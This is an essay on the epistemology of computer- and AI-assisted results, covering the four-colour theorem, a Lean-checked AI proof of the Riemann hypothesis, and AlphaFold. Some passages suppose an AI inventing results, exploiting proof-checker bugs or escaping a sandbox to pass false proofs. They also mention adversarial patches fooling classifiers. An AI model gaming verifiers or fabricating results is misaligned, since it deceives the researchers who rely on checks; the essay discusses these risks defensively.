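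The story fits the computer of 1976 rather badly. The Martians have no idea how Simon arrives at his unproved results, whereas Appel and Haken had specified what their program would do, and a sceptic could write another program to do the same job. The story much better describes a mathematician who accepts a theorem from an AI assistant without seeing a proof. No programmer wrote out the steps by which the assistant reaches its answer, and the mathematician believes the answer because the assistant has done well on problems where people could check the result.

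Unlike Simon, who never seems to be wrong, assistants sometimes make mistakes. But the mathematician can ask an assistant for a proof and try to check it, which the Martians have apparently stopped doing with Simon. The Martians could at least hold Simon to account if one of his theorems turned out to be false.

A reliabilist would say that the Martians know Simon's theorems if he really is reliable and they have no reason to doubt him. Their knowledge would be empirical, like Edith's knowledge of the rate at which light produces charmed particles, and they would not understand why the theorems are true.

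### Proofs and the checking of proofs

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with its verification. He argued that people survey an argument to find out whether it is a proof, and that surveying it does not make it one. A good mathematician's proof is still a proof in the ordinary sense when a student cannot follow it, and Teller thought the same was true when a computer used the methods people use. Womack (1993), in *The Crucial Role of Proof*, defends a similar position and adds that surveyability and formalizability often conflict, because writing out the logical steps more fully makes the text longer and harder for a person to read.

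Teller seems right about what a proof is. But someone can have a correct proof on her hard drive and no idea that it is correct, so we can't conclude from his point who knows the theorem. His comparison also leaves out that the good mathematician, at least, follows her own proof. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, think it matters a great deal that someone does. They accept dependence on human experts because the experts have the understanding and others can question them. If no human understands what an AI system has produced, the whole community lacks that understanding, even if the system is reliable enough to give people knowledge.

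Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker gave a different argument in the same year. They agreed that calculation brings an empirical element into a proof, but denied that this was new, since mathematicians had been calculating in proofs for centuries. Someone who multiplies two long numbers in the middle of a proof relies on having copied the digits correctly and on being good at arithmetic, which are facts about her rather than about numbers. Long proofs also depend on memory. A reader who has reached page 200 relies on her recollection that the lemma on page 12 was sound, and for results from other papers she usually relies on colleagues.

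The history of the problem supports them. Kempe's proof was short enough for anyone to survey, but it was wrong. Appel and Haken argued that when calculations are long and routine, checking a program is probably more efficient than checking a person's work. The logician Dag Prawitz agrees with Tymoczko that people know such theorems only a posteriori, but still thinks a computer's report of a proof can be more trustworthy than a person's. So we have no reason to suppose that knowledge always becomes less secure when it becomes more empirical.

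### Burge and the rational source

Tyler Burge went further in a lecture published in 1998 and denied that the computer had made the knowledge empirical. His argument depends on a distinction between justification and entitlement. According to a review of his essay collection *Cognition through Understanding*, a person has a justification when she can cite good reasons for her belief, but she can have an entitlement without being able to cite any.

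A mathematician halfway through a proof may stop to wonder whether she has already proved a certain lemma, remember that she has, and carry on. Duede and Davey, who defend Burge on this point, note that the mathematician does not add a premise about how good her memory is. If she needed one, mathematical papers would be full of claims about their authors' memories. Burge regards memory as a resource for reasoning, and holds that people may believe what such a resource gives them unless they have grounds for doubt. A thermometer is not such a resource, because someone who trusts its reading is doing more than reasoning.

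Burge put Appel and Haken's computer in the same class as memory. Their program handled the configurations one at a time, as they would have done themselves with endless patience. At any moment they could in principle have said which configuration it was working on and what it was doing with it. An earlier program, for the discharging, had begun to surprise them with strategies cleverer than their own, but they discarded it and did that part by hand. They had to test the computer first, but in Burge's view the tests showed only that it could do their reasoning for them. He thought its reliability never became a premise in the argument for the theorem, although news of a fault in the computer would have been a defeater.

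If Appel and Haken needed good test results before they could rely on the machine, those results seem to be part of their justification for believing the theorem. But this is a disagreement about which kind of knowledge they had, and Burge and Tymoczko agree that Appel and Haken knew the theorem.

Burge's principle covers intelligible statements that a rational source presents as true, and an AI assistant's answers are intelligible and usually sound like assertions. A person's clear and detailed proof is some evidence of competence, because it is hard to write well about a subject one does not understand. But an assistant can write a wrong proof that reads just as well as a right one. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that AI tools "do not rate their own confidence accurately"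 and may always sound completely certain. A researcher who defers to the assistant then loses the warning that a hesitant colleague would give. So she could lose an entitlement to believe the assistant as easily as she could lose the default right that anti-reductionists give to hearers.

Burge would probably not have granted her the entitlement in the first place. He imagined a mathematical genius, much like Simon, whose explanations are so opaque that nobody really understands his reasoning. People could trust this genius because of his past successes, but they would not have the a priori warrant that Appel and Haken had. Duede and Davey extend the point to neural networks. Suppose a network has learned from examples to tell which graphs can be coloured with four colours, has never made a mistake, and passes every configuration on Appel and Haken's list. A mathematician would have strong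 inductive grounds for believing its results, but no one could say what method it used.

Memory, as Burge describes it, only preserves conclusions that someone has already reached. Malmgren's *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?* quotes Burge's remark that a purely preservative process "adds no force to a justification or entitlement". An assistant that answers a new question has to produce the reasoning, and if that reasoning is bad, there is nothing sound to preserve. This difference weakens a reply that a defender of the network might give, that memory is opaque too because nobody can follow what their own neurons are doing.

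Duede and Davey also deny that inductive grounds of this kind amount to mathematical knowledge. This seems too strict, since it would imply that an engineer who takes a theorem from a textbook, because such textbooks are nearly always right, does not know the theorem. More plausibly, she knows it empirically, and a mathematician with an equally good source could too.

They do offer a way to regain a priori knowledge. If the AI system writes its proof in a formal language, people can check it with a separate program whose workings they understand. It then doesn't matter that the system is opaque or that the proof is too long for anyone to read.

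### A simpler proof and a formal one

Mathematicians had already applied such a check to the four-colour theorem. The first step was a proof that still used a computer but was simpler in several respects. Robertson, Sanders and colleagues announced it in *A New Proof of the Four-Colour Theorem* (1996) and published the full version, which needed only 633 configurations, in 1997.

Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, was not satisfied with either proof, because both combined text that people could check by reading with computer code that they could not check that way. He argued that running the same code again on the same input was weak evidence, because most "computer" errors are made by programmers, and the computer will repeat them every time. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had proposed a remedy in his *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986).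 He thought that a more convincing proof would need to use the computer more. In his view, the aim should be to write a program and prove that if it outputs "yes", the theorem is true.

Gonthier and his colleagues achieved this with Coq, a system that checks formal proofs, as the newer system Lean does. In 2000 they formalized part of the code from the 1997 proof, but they still had to determine whether they had correctly stated what the code was supposed to do. They therefore decided to formalize the entire proof, and finished in 2005. For the reductions, they proved that any configuration their checking procedure accepts is reducible, so Coq only had to run the procedure on each of the 633 configurations. Within the formal proof, a check of 20 million cases became a calculation almost as trivial as verifying that 2 + 2 = 4.

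The reductions, which no person could follow, were the easiest part to formalize and took a few months of part-time work. The graph theory took years, because mathematicians had relied on pictures and on what Gonthier calls "folklore".

*How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* distinguishes whether a formal text is a correct derivation from whether it proves the theorem its authors claim. Independent checking programs can answer the first question, but the second has no technical answer. For the four-colour theorem, a sceptic still has to read the definitions and decide whether they capture what Guthrie meant by maps, countries and borders. Gonthier's team reduced this reading to about 40 lines of elementary topology and 100 lines on the real numbers.

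The sceptic also has to trust the checker, and Gonthier grants that people establish its reliability empirically, by running it on many inputs. Tymoczko's empirical premise therefore remains, but it now applies to a general-purpose program that many people have tried on unrelated proofs, rather than to code that two mathematicians and a graduate student wrote for a single problem. Mathematicians have been satisfied with this. *What is a Theorem?* (2017) reports many years of questions about the 1976 proof but no serious qualms about Gonthier's approach, although it still describes the evidence as coming from "computational experiments".

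Certainty about the theorem has not brought much understanding of it. Gonthier did find some elegant new mathematics because he had to make every step explicit in the formal language. But Thomas, who co-wrote the 1997 proof, said in *An update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the result was "not yet fully understood". A mathematician who cites the theorem today knows that no map needs a fifth colour. If a student asks her why, she can explain the plan of the proof, but for the 633 configurations she can only say that a computer has checked them.

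## The Riemann hypothesis and a proof of 17 million lines

The formal proof of the four-colour theorem followed a plan that mathematicians had already published. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis that followed no such plan. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, and admitted that he had not mastered large parts of it. The next day the maintainers of the proof checker Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct, though nobody could yet explain it from beginning to end.

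### What Alpöge released

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Primes thin out as numbers grow, and near a large number *x* roughly one integer in ln *x* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a million, that is about one in 14. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains the hypothesis by comparing the primes with a random model in which each integer *x* has an independent 1/ln *x* chance of being prime. If the hypothesis is true, the actual number of primes up to *n* differs from the number expected in this model by not much more than √*n*. There are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and the difference there would be at most something like a million.

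Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 as a claim about the zeta function, which takes a complex number as input and encodes the primes. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and mathematicians call these zeros trivial. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part ½, so they all lie on a single vertical line. A nontrivial zero off this line would make the count of primes swing further from its expected value. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that thousands of published results assume there are no such zeros.

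Alpöge published a four-page note and an archive of 175,187 files. The files contain about 17 million lines of Lean code with no comments, including some 819,000 theorems and lemmas. One of these is the Riemann hypothesis. Four more state a generalized version, which covers primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

The timeline in his note runs from 6 October to 16 November. The argument builds on a method of Stepanov's, which proves a counterpart of the hypothesis in another part of mathematics using polynomials that vanish many times at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repeated vanishing. Alpöge worked out a simplified setting in which something similar happened and directed the work towards it. Claude then proposed the step Alpöge considers decisive, a very long chain of "theta lifts", which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another.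 From there Claude did much of the work in areas where Alpöge had little expertise.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof without this guidance. But the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, cannot tell how much of the credit belongs to Alpöge's skill with AI systems and how much to his access to better models and more computing power.

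There was no paper because it would have been too long for anyone to read. Alpöge had drafted a prose version with Claude and said it was more than 250,000 pages long. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that he later said this figure was a joke and the real draft had about 60,000 pages. At an hour a page, which is quick for unfamiliar mathematics, reading 60,000 pages would take about thirty working years.

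On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a much shorter rewrite of the proof, covering the same five theorems. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) gives its length as about 76,000 lines in a compact edition and 300,000 in a more readable one.

### How Lean checks a proof

A theorem in Lean has a statement and a proof, which Lean treats differently. The smallest example in *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) states that 2 = 2 and has the word "sorry" where the proof should be. "Sorry" is a placeholder that can stand in for a proof of any statement, true or false, so a theorem that relies on it has not been proved yet.

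Every object in Lean has a type, such as "natural number" for 7. A statement is also a type, and its proofs are the objects of that type, called proof terms. Proving a statement therefore means constructing a proof term for it. For example, the proof term for the statement that the square of an odd number is odd is a function. It takes a number *n*, together with a proof that *n* = 2*k* + 1 for some *k*, and returns a proof that *n*² has the same form. That proof consists of the number 2*k*² + 2*k* and a calculation showing that *n*² is twice this number plus one. If the term supplied 2*k*² + *k* instead, the calculation would fail and Lean would reject the term.

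People and AI systems usually write short commands called tactics, and Lean builds the proof term from them. A small program called the kernel then checks the term against a fixed set of logical rules. The result doesn't depend on whether a professor, a student or an AI system produced the term, or on how many failed attempts came first.

Proofs can also cite earlier ones. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that Mathlib has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. Hales also addresses the worry that Lean's logic might be unsound. A 1997 paper showed how to translate ordinary set theory into a logic of this kind, and a version of that logic back into set theory with some extra axioms. A contradiction in the logic would therefore imply one in a slightly strengthened set theory, which would be alarming even apart from its effect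 on computer proofs.

### The four checks

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who runs the Xena blog about Lean, published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) eight days before Alpöge's release. It lists four questions to ask about any AI-written proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' certificate of 21 November, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), answers them in turn.

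**Does the formal statement match what mathematicians mean?** Buzzard illustrates the danger with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for any natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* and any *n* of at least 3. The error is easy to miss. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and nobody could prove it. An error that makes a statement trivially true is worse, because the kernel will accept the easy proof.

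A formal statement may also be correct without being the theorem that a paper claims to prove. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. One of these papers claims to settle a conjecture from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

As with the four-colour theorem, people have to catch errors like these by reading the definitions. They had mostly done this already for the Riemann hypothesis, since its statement was in Mathlib before Alpöge used it and experts in both Lean and number theory had vetted it. The statement says that if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither a trivial zero nor 1 (where the function has no ordinary value), then the real part of *s* is ½.

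Someone who distrusts Mathlib's definition of the zeta function can turn to Robin's inequality, which volunteers obtained by combining the proof with an existing formalization. The inequality is an elementary statement about sums of divisors that is equivalent to the hypothesis and doesn't mention the zeta function.

Buzzard's contrasting example is the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom announced it had formally proved. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the system managed to prove it.

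**Does the code compile?** This check rules out missing files and steps that Lean rejects, but it can be hard to run. When Anthropic sent Buzzard 13 million lines of code for Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and he declined to say anything about the proof until he had compiled it on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores. Dozens of people reported that Alpöge's library compiled, and they all obtained the same raw proof file from it.

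A proof can compile even if it contains "sorry" or an extra axiom that assumes the hard part. Volunteers searched the source for both and listed the axioms on which the five theorems depend. They found only Lean's three standard axioms. People must still decide whether to accept those, though mathematicians who accept ordinary set theory have little reason to object.

A library of 17 million lines could redefine a familiar term, so that a theorem that looks like the Riemann hypothesis means something trivial. To rule this out, the community wrote a separate file that states the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools compared that statement with the theorem in Alpöge's library and found them identical.

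One of the tools is Comparator. According to Lean's documentation, a theorem that passes is guaranteed to prove the given statement, use only axioms from a permitted list, and be accepted by the kernel. The guarantee holds only if, among other conditions, the kernel is correct and the code under test does not escape from its sandbox, an isolated part of the machine. A person has to choose the reference file and the permitted axioms, and decide whether these conditions hold.

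**Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel?** Lean's kernel had failed only a few months earlier. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* describes an error that let the kernel accept a proof of a contradiction, from which anything follows. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of the report. More worryingly, the file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main checker written outside the Lean project, so two checkers written by different people are evidently less independent than one would hope.

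The community checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Lean's kernel and several others, written in different programming languages. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof if set theory is consistent. All the kernels checked an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the source files could not interfere. People still have to judge whether so many programs could share a fault that this proof depends on.

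Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit Lean's remaining weaknesses to prove a false statement, but he saw no sign that this had happened here. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* announces a wager on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-written proof will pass Comparator and take experts at least 48 hours to expose.

### Who knew it, and when

In October Alpöge had a promising idea, but he could follow only part of Claude's work. If Claude told him that a step held, he had about as much reason to believe it as he would have to believe any capable but fallible source. Once the formal proof was complete, he had excellent grounds for believing the hypothesis, provided that he had run Lean on the finished library and knew that its last theorem was Mathlib's statement of it. On most accounts of knowledge, he would then have known that the hypothesis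 was true. But he would have known it largely as an outsider does, by knowing that the proof had passed Lean's check. In his note he is appropriately cautious and says only that he believes he has discovered a proof.

A number theorist who read the note that morning had much less evidence. Every year people announce that they have proved the hypothesis, and they are nearly always mistaken. Alpöge, though, was a serious mathematician who had released code that anyone could test, which gave her good reason to pay attention to his proof but hardly enough to know it was right. Aaronson wrote that day that he wasn't completely sure, but would bet that the proof would stand.

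By 23:51 UTC on the same day, two independent kernels had accepted the complete proof, according to the volunteer guide *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). After the certificate the next afternoon, she could know the hypothesis in the way that Edith, the theorist in the charm experiment, knew the published rate, by relying on other people's reports of careful work. On the morning of 22 November, some of the longest runs on the original proof were still unfinished, and Buzzard had said that he was waiting for Comparator. Those who wanted a full run could have one by 26 November, when all six kernels accepted the compact version after five hours.

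The volunteers who ran the checks learned something narrower at first hand, namely that the code proves a certain formal statement. Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, compiled all 175,187 files, listed the axioms, replayed every file through Lean's kernel and ran nanoda on the nearly 1.5 million declarations that the theorems depend on. A volunteer with no training in number theory could have run the same checks and learned the same thing, but to know that the statement is the Riemann hypothesis, they would have had to rely on the experts who had read the definitions.

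Rubinstein, however, ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. If his belief depended on its report of the checkers' results, he would still be taking Claude's word. But he published his scripts and a log that includes the problems he met. Andrew Sutherland at MIT and others obtained the same results on their own machines, so a false report from one assistant would have stood out.

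So the checking justified all these people's belief, and Claude's say-so contributed almost nothing. If it had emerged on 22 November that Claude had been inventing results in other fields all autumn, the certificate would have been as good as before. The justification would have been defeated if someone had found a fault common to all the checkers, however good Claude's record was. Claude's conduct would have mattered if it had been hunting for bugs in Lean. A pass would then have been weaker evidence, because a checker's record with honest proofs is little evidence of how it handles proofs designed to exploit its bugs. The certified checkers and the inert export protect against this possibility, and without them it would be harder to say that the belief was safe.

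The same day, Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that also claimed to prove the generalized hypothesis. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) records that within about eight hours several readers had used AI models to find what they thought were problems in the draft. Persiflage doubts the draft but does not take such reports at face value either, since ChatGPT often raises serious objections to errors that are easy to fix. An expert had been reading the draft for months, yet mathematicians accepted the machine's proof first because they had a fast way to check it.

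This also helps with the generality problem, which is that a source's reliability depends on how narrowly one describes it. Believing what an AI system says about mathematics is a mediocre process, but believing a statement whose AI-written proof has passed all four checks has been a very good one so far. Three papers in OpenAI's October release have been withdrawn over a sign error, and none came with Lean code. Aaronson knew of no AI result with a Lean certificate that anyone had needed to retract. But these results have been public for only a short time, and many of OpenAI's Lean files have not gone through all four checks, so the track record is shorter than it looks.

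The certificate covers only the formal proof. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who argue that when an AI system translates a written proof into Lean, a successful check may reveal nothing about the written version. They give an example in which the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Alpöge's release does not have this problem because it has no written version, but readers will need to check any future paper that explains the proof.

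### Explaining the proof

Mathematicians soon pointed out that they still lacked an explanation. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) listed three AI-assisted results announced that day, from most to least "digested". The first had a paper that people could read, the second had a rough paper whose strategy was clear, and the third, the Riemann hypothesis, had only Lean code. He expected the digestion to take some time, but thought having a human author to ask would help. Aaronson thinks mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, and that this will probably take years.

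Buzzard had reacted similarly to the machine proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he had compiled the code himself and congratulated Anthropic, but said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. Mathematicians had understood that theorem's proof since the 1990s. The Riemann hypothesis is different because the new code contains ideas no person has written down elsewhere.

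Brian Conrad, a number theorist, told the New York Times that it was "completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Persiflage disagrees. He writes, "Now the work on RH can begin", and asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof away. He thinks the objection belongs to a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it, and that this is no longer the case.

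Some of that work began within hours. The volunteers' guide breaks the argument into three stages:

1. A long construction from modern number theory shows that certain sums over primes never rise much above √*x* on suitable stretches of numbers.
2. A zero of the zeta function to the right of the line would force those sums higher, so there are no zeros there.
3. The zeta function has a mirror symmetry about the line, so a zero on the left would have a partner on the right. There are therefore none on the left either.

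Nearly all the difficulty is in the first stage, since the second and third use methods that number theorists understand well. Rubinstein's working guide, written with three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and reduced the first stage to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical terms, without proving any of them outright. Mathematicians could therefore soon explain why the theorem follows from the first stage, which is a start on surveying the whole proof, but not why the first stage holds.

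Checking a proof can help people towards understanding it. According to slides from Lean (2026), Johan Commelin led a team that verified a theorem of Peter Scholze, who had "small lingering doubts" about its proof. With Lean as a guide, the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. The risk is that nobody does the slow work of understanding once a proof has been verified. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) favour formalizing mathematics on a large scale, but warn that a rushed effort would probably do lasting damage.

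### Verified findings and understood findings

Heidari and Mohseni call a finding verified when someone has checked its correctness by methods the community accepts, such as replication or formal proof. They call a verified finding understood when members of the community can also explain, defend and contest it. No single person has to grasp all of it, as long as the grasp is spread among people who can question one another. By these definitions, the Riemann hypothesis has been verified since 21 November 2026 but is not yet understood.

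Their labelling rule requires researchers who report a result found by AI to state whether any human can explain why it holds. Their dependence rule requires researchers to disclose when an argument relies on a finding nobody understands. They also want funders to pay for explaining such findings, beginning with those whose failure would do serious harm and those on which many other results depend.

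Mathematicians already follow something like the dependence rule. For more than a century they have written "assuming the Riemann hypothesis" in theorems that needed it. Now they can drop the assumption, but under the rule they would replace it with a note that nobody can yet explain the proof. Readers would then know that there is no one to ask if they want to extend the argument, or find out what went wrong after a surprise. The note wouldn't mean that the theorem is doubtful, since the checks are better than most refereeing. If one paper uses the hypothesis and a second paper cites only the first, the second would also need to repeat the note, or its readers wouldn't see the dependence.

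A yes-or-no label is rather crude, however. Heidari and Mohseni accept that understanding comes in degrees, and in late November people understood two of this proof's three stages. The proof of the four-colour theorem has been partly understood for fifty years. It would be more useful to label the part nobody can explain than to label the whole proof by whether anybody can explain it.

The rules depend on the view that human understanding is one of the indispensable aims of science. Heidari and Mohseni hold this view, following the philosopher Finnur Dellsén, who argues that science progresses when scientists can correctly explain or predict more of the world. A verified finding that nobody understands is then only potential progress.

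Alexander Bird, the best-known defender of the opposing view, holds that scientific progress is the accumulation of knowledge. He argues that believing more truths is not enough, because a community that reached the truth by luck or by a hopeless method would not have advanced. The Riemann hypothesis fits his account well. Riemann thought it very probable, and many mathematicians were already relying on it, so the proof changed few minds about whether it was true but gave mathematicians the right to be sure. Theorems that had needed it as an assumption no longer did, even before anyone could explain the proof. Calling this "potential" progress seems too grudging.

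But knowing only that the hypothesis is true mattered less than its fame suggests. An AI system had already shown, in a result that Quanta reported in October, that the zeros lie within 3/8 of the line, and Aaronson thinks this weaker theorem already had most of the consequences for number theory. Mathematicians wanted the ideas in the proof. Otherwise they would have had little reason to care so much about the final step, or to start analyzing the proof the same evening. Bird can reply that knowing why a theorem holds is further knowledge, so his account also counts the explanation as progress. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about a field that keeps adding verified results without ever explaining them, which Bird would have to say is advancing.

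How bad that would be depends on what people want the results for. In pure mathematics it would defeat much of the purpose. In medicine it is sometimes tolerable, and Heidari and Mohseni accept doctors using a treatment that has passed clinical trials even if no one can yet explain how it works. Doctors gave general anaesthetics for more than a century without such an explanation, and they still prescribe lithium without a complete one.

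## AlphaFold's protein structures

A computer can check every step of a formal proof, but to check a claim about a protein's shape, someone has to make the protein and measure it, which may take months. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts these shapes, and by 2022 its public database held 214 million predictions. Experimenters will never measure more than a small fraction of these proteins. Unlike a conversational AI assistant, AlphaFold does one job, so scientists can measure its track record far more precisely. Philosophers have used it to argue about whether a good track record is enough for knowledge.

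### What AlphaFold predicts

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists also call residues. In water the chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does in the body. Biologists can easily read the order of the residues from DNA, but finding the shape is slow and expensive. By 2020 experimenters had deposited about 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, the main public archive.

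A user gives AlphaFold a protein's sequence of residues. The system looks up related sequences from other organisms, because two residues that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as the protein evolves. From these sequences, and sometimes from the measured structure of a similar protein, a neural network computes where the atoms are. Its developers trained the network by adjusting its parameters until its output matched measured structures from the Protein Data Bank. They built in some of what biologists know about proteins, but there is no general theory of folding that they could have included.

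AlphaFold also returns a confidence score, called pLDDT, for every residue. The score runs from 0 to 100 and estimates how well the prediction around that residue would agree with a measured structure. Biologists treat scores above 90 as very high confidence and scores from 70 to 90 as moderate to high. Low scores can also be informative, because they often occur where the chain has no fixed shape.

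### Tests against experiment

Since 1994 research groups have tested their methods for predicting protein structures in a series of blind trials called CASP. The organisers choose proteins whose measured structures are not yet public, so nobody can adjust a prediction to fit the answer. A score above 90 out of 100 counts as close to experimental quality. *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024), a review by Google DeepMind's own staff, reports that predictions rarely reached that level before the 2020 trial, when AlphaFold 2 reached it for most of the proteins.

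Later comparisons show more about what a user can rely on. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared the predictions with the X-ray evidence behind measured structures. Crystallographers direct X-rays at a crystal of the protein, compute a map of where its electrons are, and build a model of the atoms to fit the map. The team recomputed 102 of these maps using AlphaFold's predictions but not the published models, which if anything should have favoured AlphaFold. The published models still had an average correlation of 0.86 with the maps, compared with 0.56 for the predictions.

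Many of the differences were small. Across a larger set of 215 proteins, the backbone of the typical prediction differed from the published model by 1.0 ångström (Å), which is a ten-billionth of a metre and less than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. Two measured structures of the same protein, taken from crystals that pack it differently, typically differ by 0.6 Å. Errors were also smaller where the confidence score was higher:

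| Confidence score | Median error | Share of residues off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

Even among the residues with the highest scores, one in ten was misplaced by more than 2 Å. In one protein, a stretch of six such residues fitted the map badly, while the published model fitted it closely.

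The team also looked at side chains, the parts of the residues that stick out from the backbone and often determine what the protein binds to. Among the side chains that AlphaFold predicted with moderate or high confidence, 20% differed substantially from the published model, and 7% of the total clearly contradicted the map. For pairs of measured structures, the figures were 6% and 2%. AlphaFold was no more accurate on the 733 residues that the original papers had singled out for discussion, where accuracy matters most, and 7% of these also contradicted the map.

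These proteins were probably harder than average, because the crystallographers who first solved them apparently could not use a similar known structure as a starting point. Error rates for more familiar proteins may be lower. The figures are also for AlphaFold 2, which largely ignores a protein's surroundings, including any small molecules attached to it. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also covers DNA, RNA and small molecules. Experimenters still measure structures, but the main crystallography programs can now import an AlphaFold prediction as a starting point. Terwilliger's team recommends treating predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and confirming the details by experiment.

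### Nobody to vouch for the result

A biologist who downloads a prediction resembles Edith, the theorist who accepted the charm experiment's published rate without having seen the evidence. But Edith could trust the physicists who had done the work. Koskinen argues that this makes a crucial difference:

1. The necessary trust view is correct, so scientists may depend on work they cannot check only if they have good grounds to trust whoever is responsible for it.
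2. An AI system cannot answer for anything, so scientists can rely on it but not trust it.
3. Scientists may rely on an instrument they don't understand if someone else understands it and takes responsibility for it, just as people who cross a bridge trust its engineers.
4. Nobody fully understands how an opaque AI system reaches its results, and that includes its developers. So nobody can take informed responsibility for it.
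5. Scientists who use such a system therefore depend on something that no one can properly vouch for.

Koskinen concludes that philosophers' best account of how scientists can depend on one another does not cover science done with AI. She does not claim that such science produces no knowledge.

She also considers whether a scientist and an AI system could together count as a single knower, with the scientist taking responsibility for both. Pritchard and Orestis Palermos allow a person and a tool to be combined if the person is in a position to respond when something goes wrong. Koskinen doubts that users of opaque systems are in that position. She describes an experiment in which researchers designed a small, brightly coloured patch that made image classifiers classify almost any scene containing it as a toaster. A scientist would probably notice if a classifier labelled a seagull a toaster,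 but she could easily miss a subtler mistake. Similarly, a biologist would notice if AlphaFold predicted a chain that passed through itself, but not if it predicted a plausible loop in the wrong place.

Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, offers AlphaFold 2 as a counterexample. He argues that scientists can rely on an opaque system without trusting anyone to understand it, as long as tests have compellingly established its reliability in the relevant context. Scientists still need to trust the researchers who ran the tests. This seems right about AlphaFold. A crystallographer can answer for a measured structure, and the organisers of CASP can answer for keeping it secret, even if none of them knows anything about neural networks.

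But these people can vouch only for how often AlphaFold was right about the proteins they tested, all of which experimenters had managed to measure. A biologist interested in a protein that nobody has been able to crystallise has to decide whether it belongs to the same context as the tested ones, and she can't tell from the test results. This is the generality problem again, and it is most serious for the proteins that people have the least other evidence about.

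Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, accepts that science requires trust between responsible agents, but thinks Koskinen is too demanding when she requires someone to fully understand how a system works in order to take responsibility for it. Peters proposes that it is enough to be able to design, monitor and control the system so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. He points out that parents are responsible for what their three-year-old does, although they often have no idea why he does it and his brain is more complex than any AI system. Researchers do not fully understand their own minds either, so if full understanding were necessary, no researcher could take responsibility even for her own conclusions, which is absurd.

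Koskinen replied that researchers don't have to explain what happened in their heads, because they can publicly give other scientists the information needed to judge a conclusion. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), Peters responded with the example of a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She can point to the plaques in the scan and mention her training and her record. Peters argues that developers can offer similar reasons for an AI system's output. Some programs highlight the features of an image that most influenced a classifier, and developers can test whether those features mattered by masking them and checking whether the classifier does worse. He grants that such explanations are imperfect, and suggests that trust and responsibility come in degrees.

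Peters is right that full understanding is too high a standard, but his example of the child is less convincing. Parents may have to pay for a window their son breaks, but that is no reason to believe him when he says who broke it. Likewise, Google DeepMind can answer for how it trained and tested AlphaFold without being able to vouch for any particular structure. Peters would reply that good training and testing make the predictions more accurate, so the developers' responsibility is more than liability for errors. But he does not say how much control is enough, and he leaves it to scientists and developers to agree on how faithful an explanation has to be.

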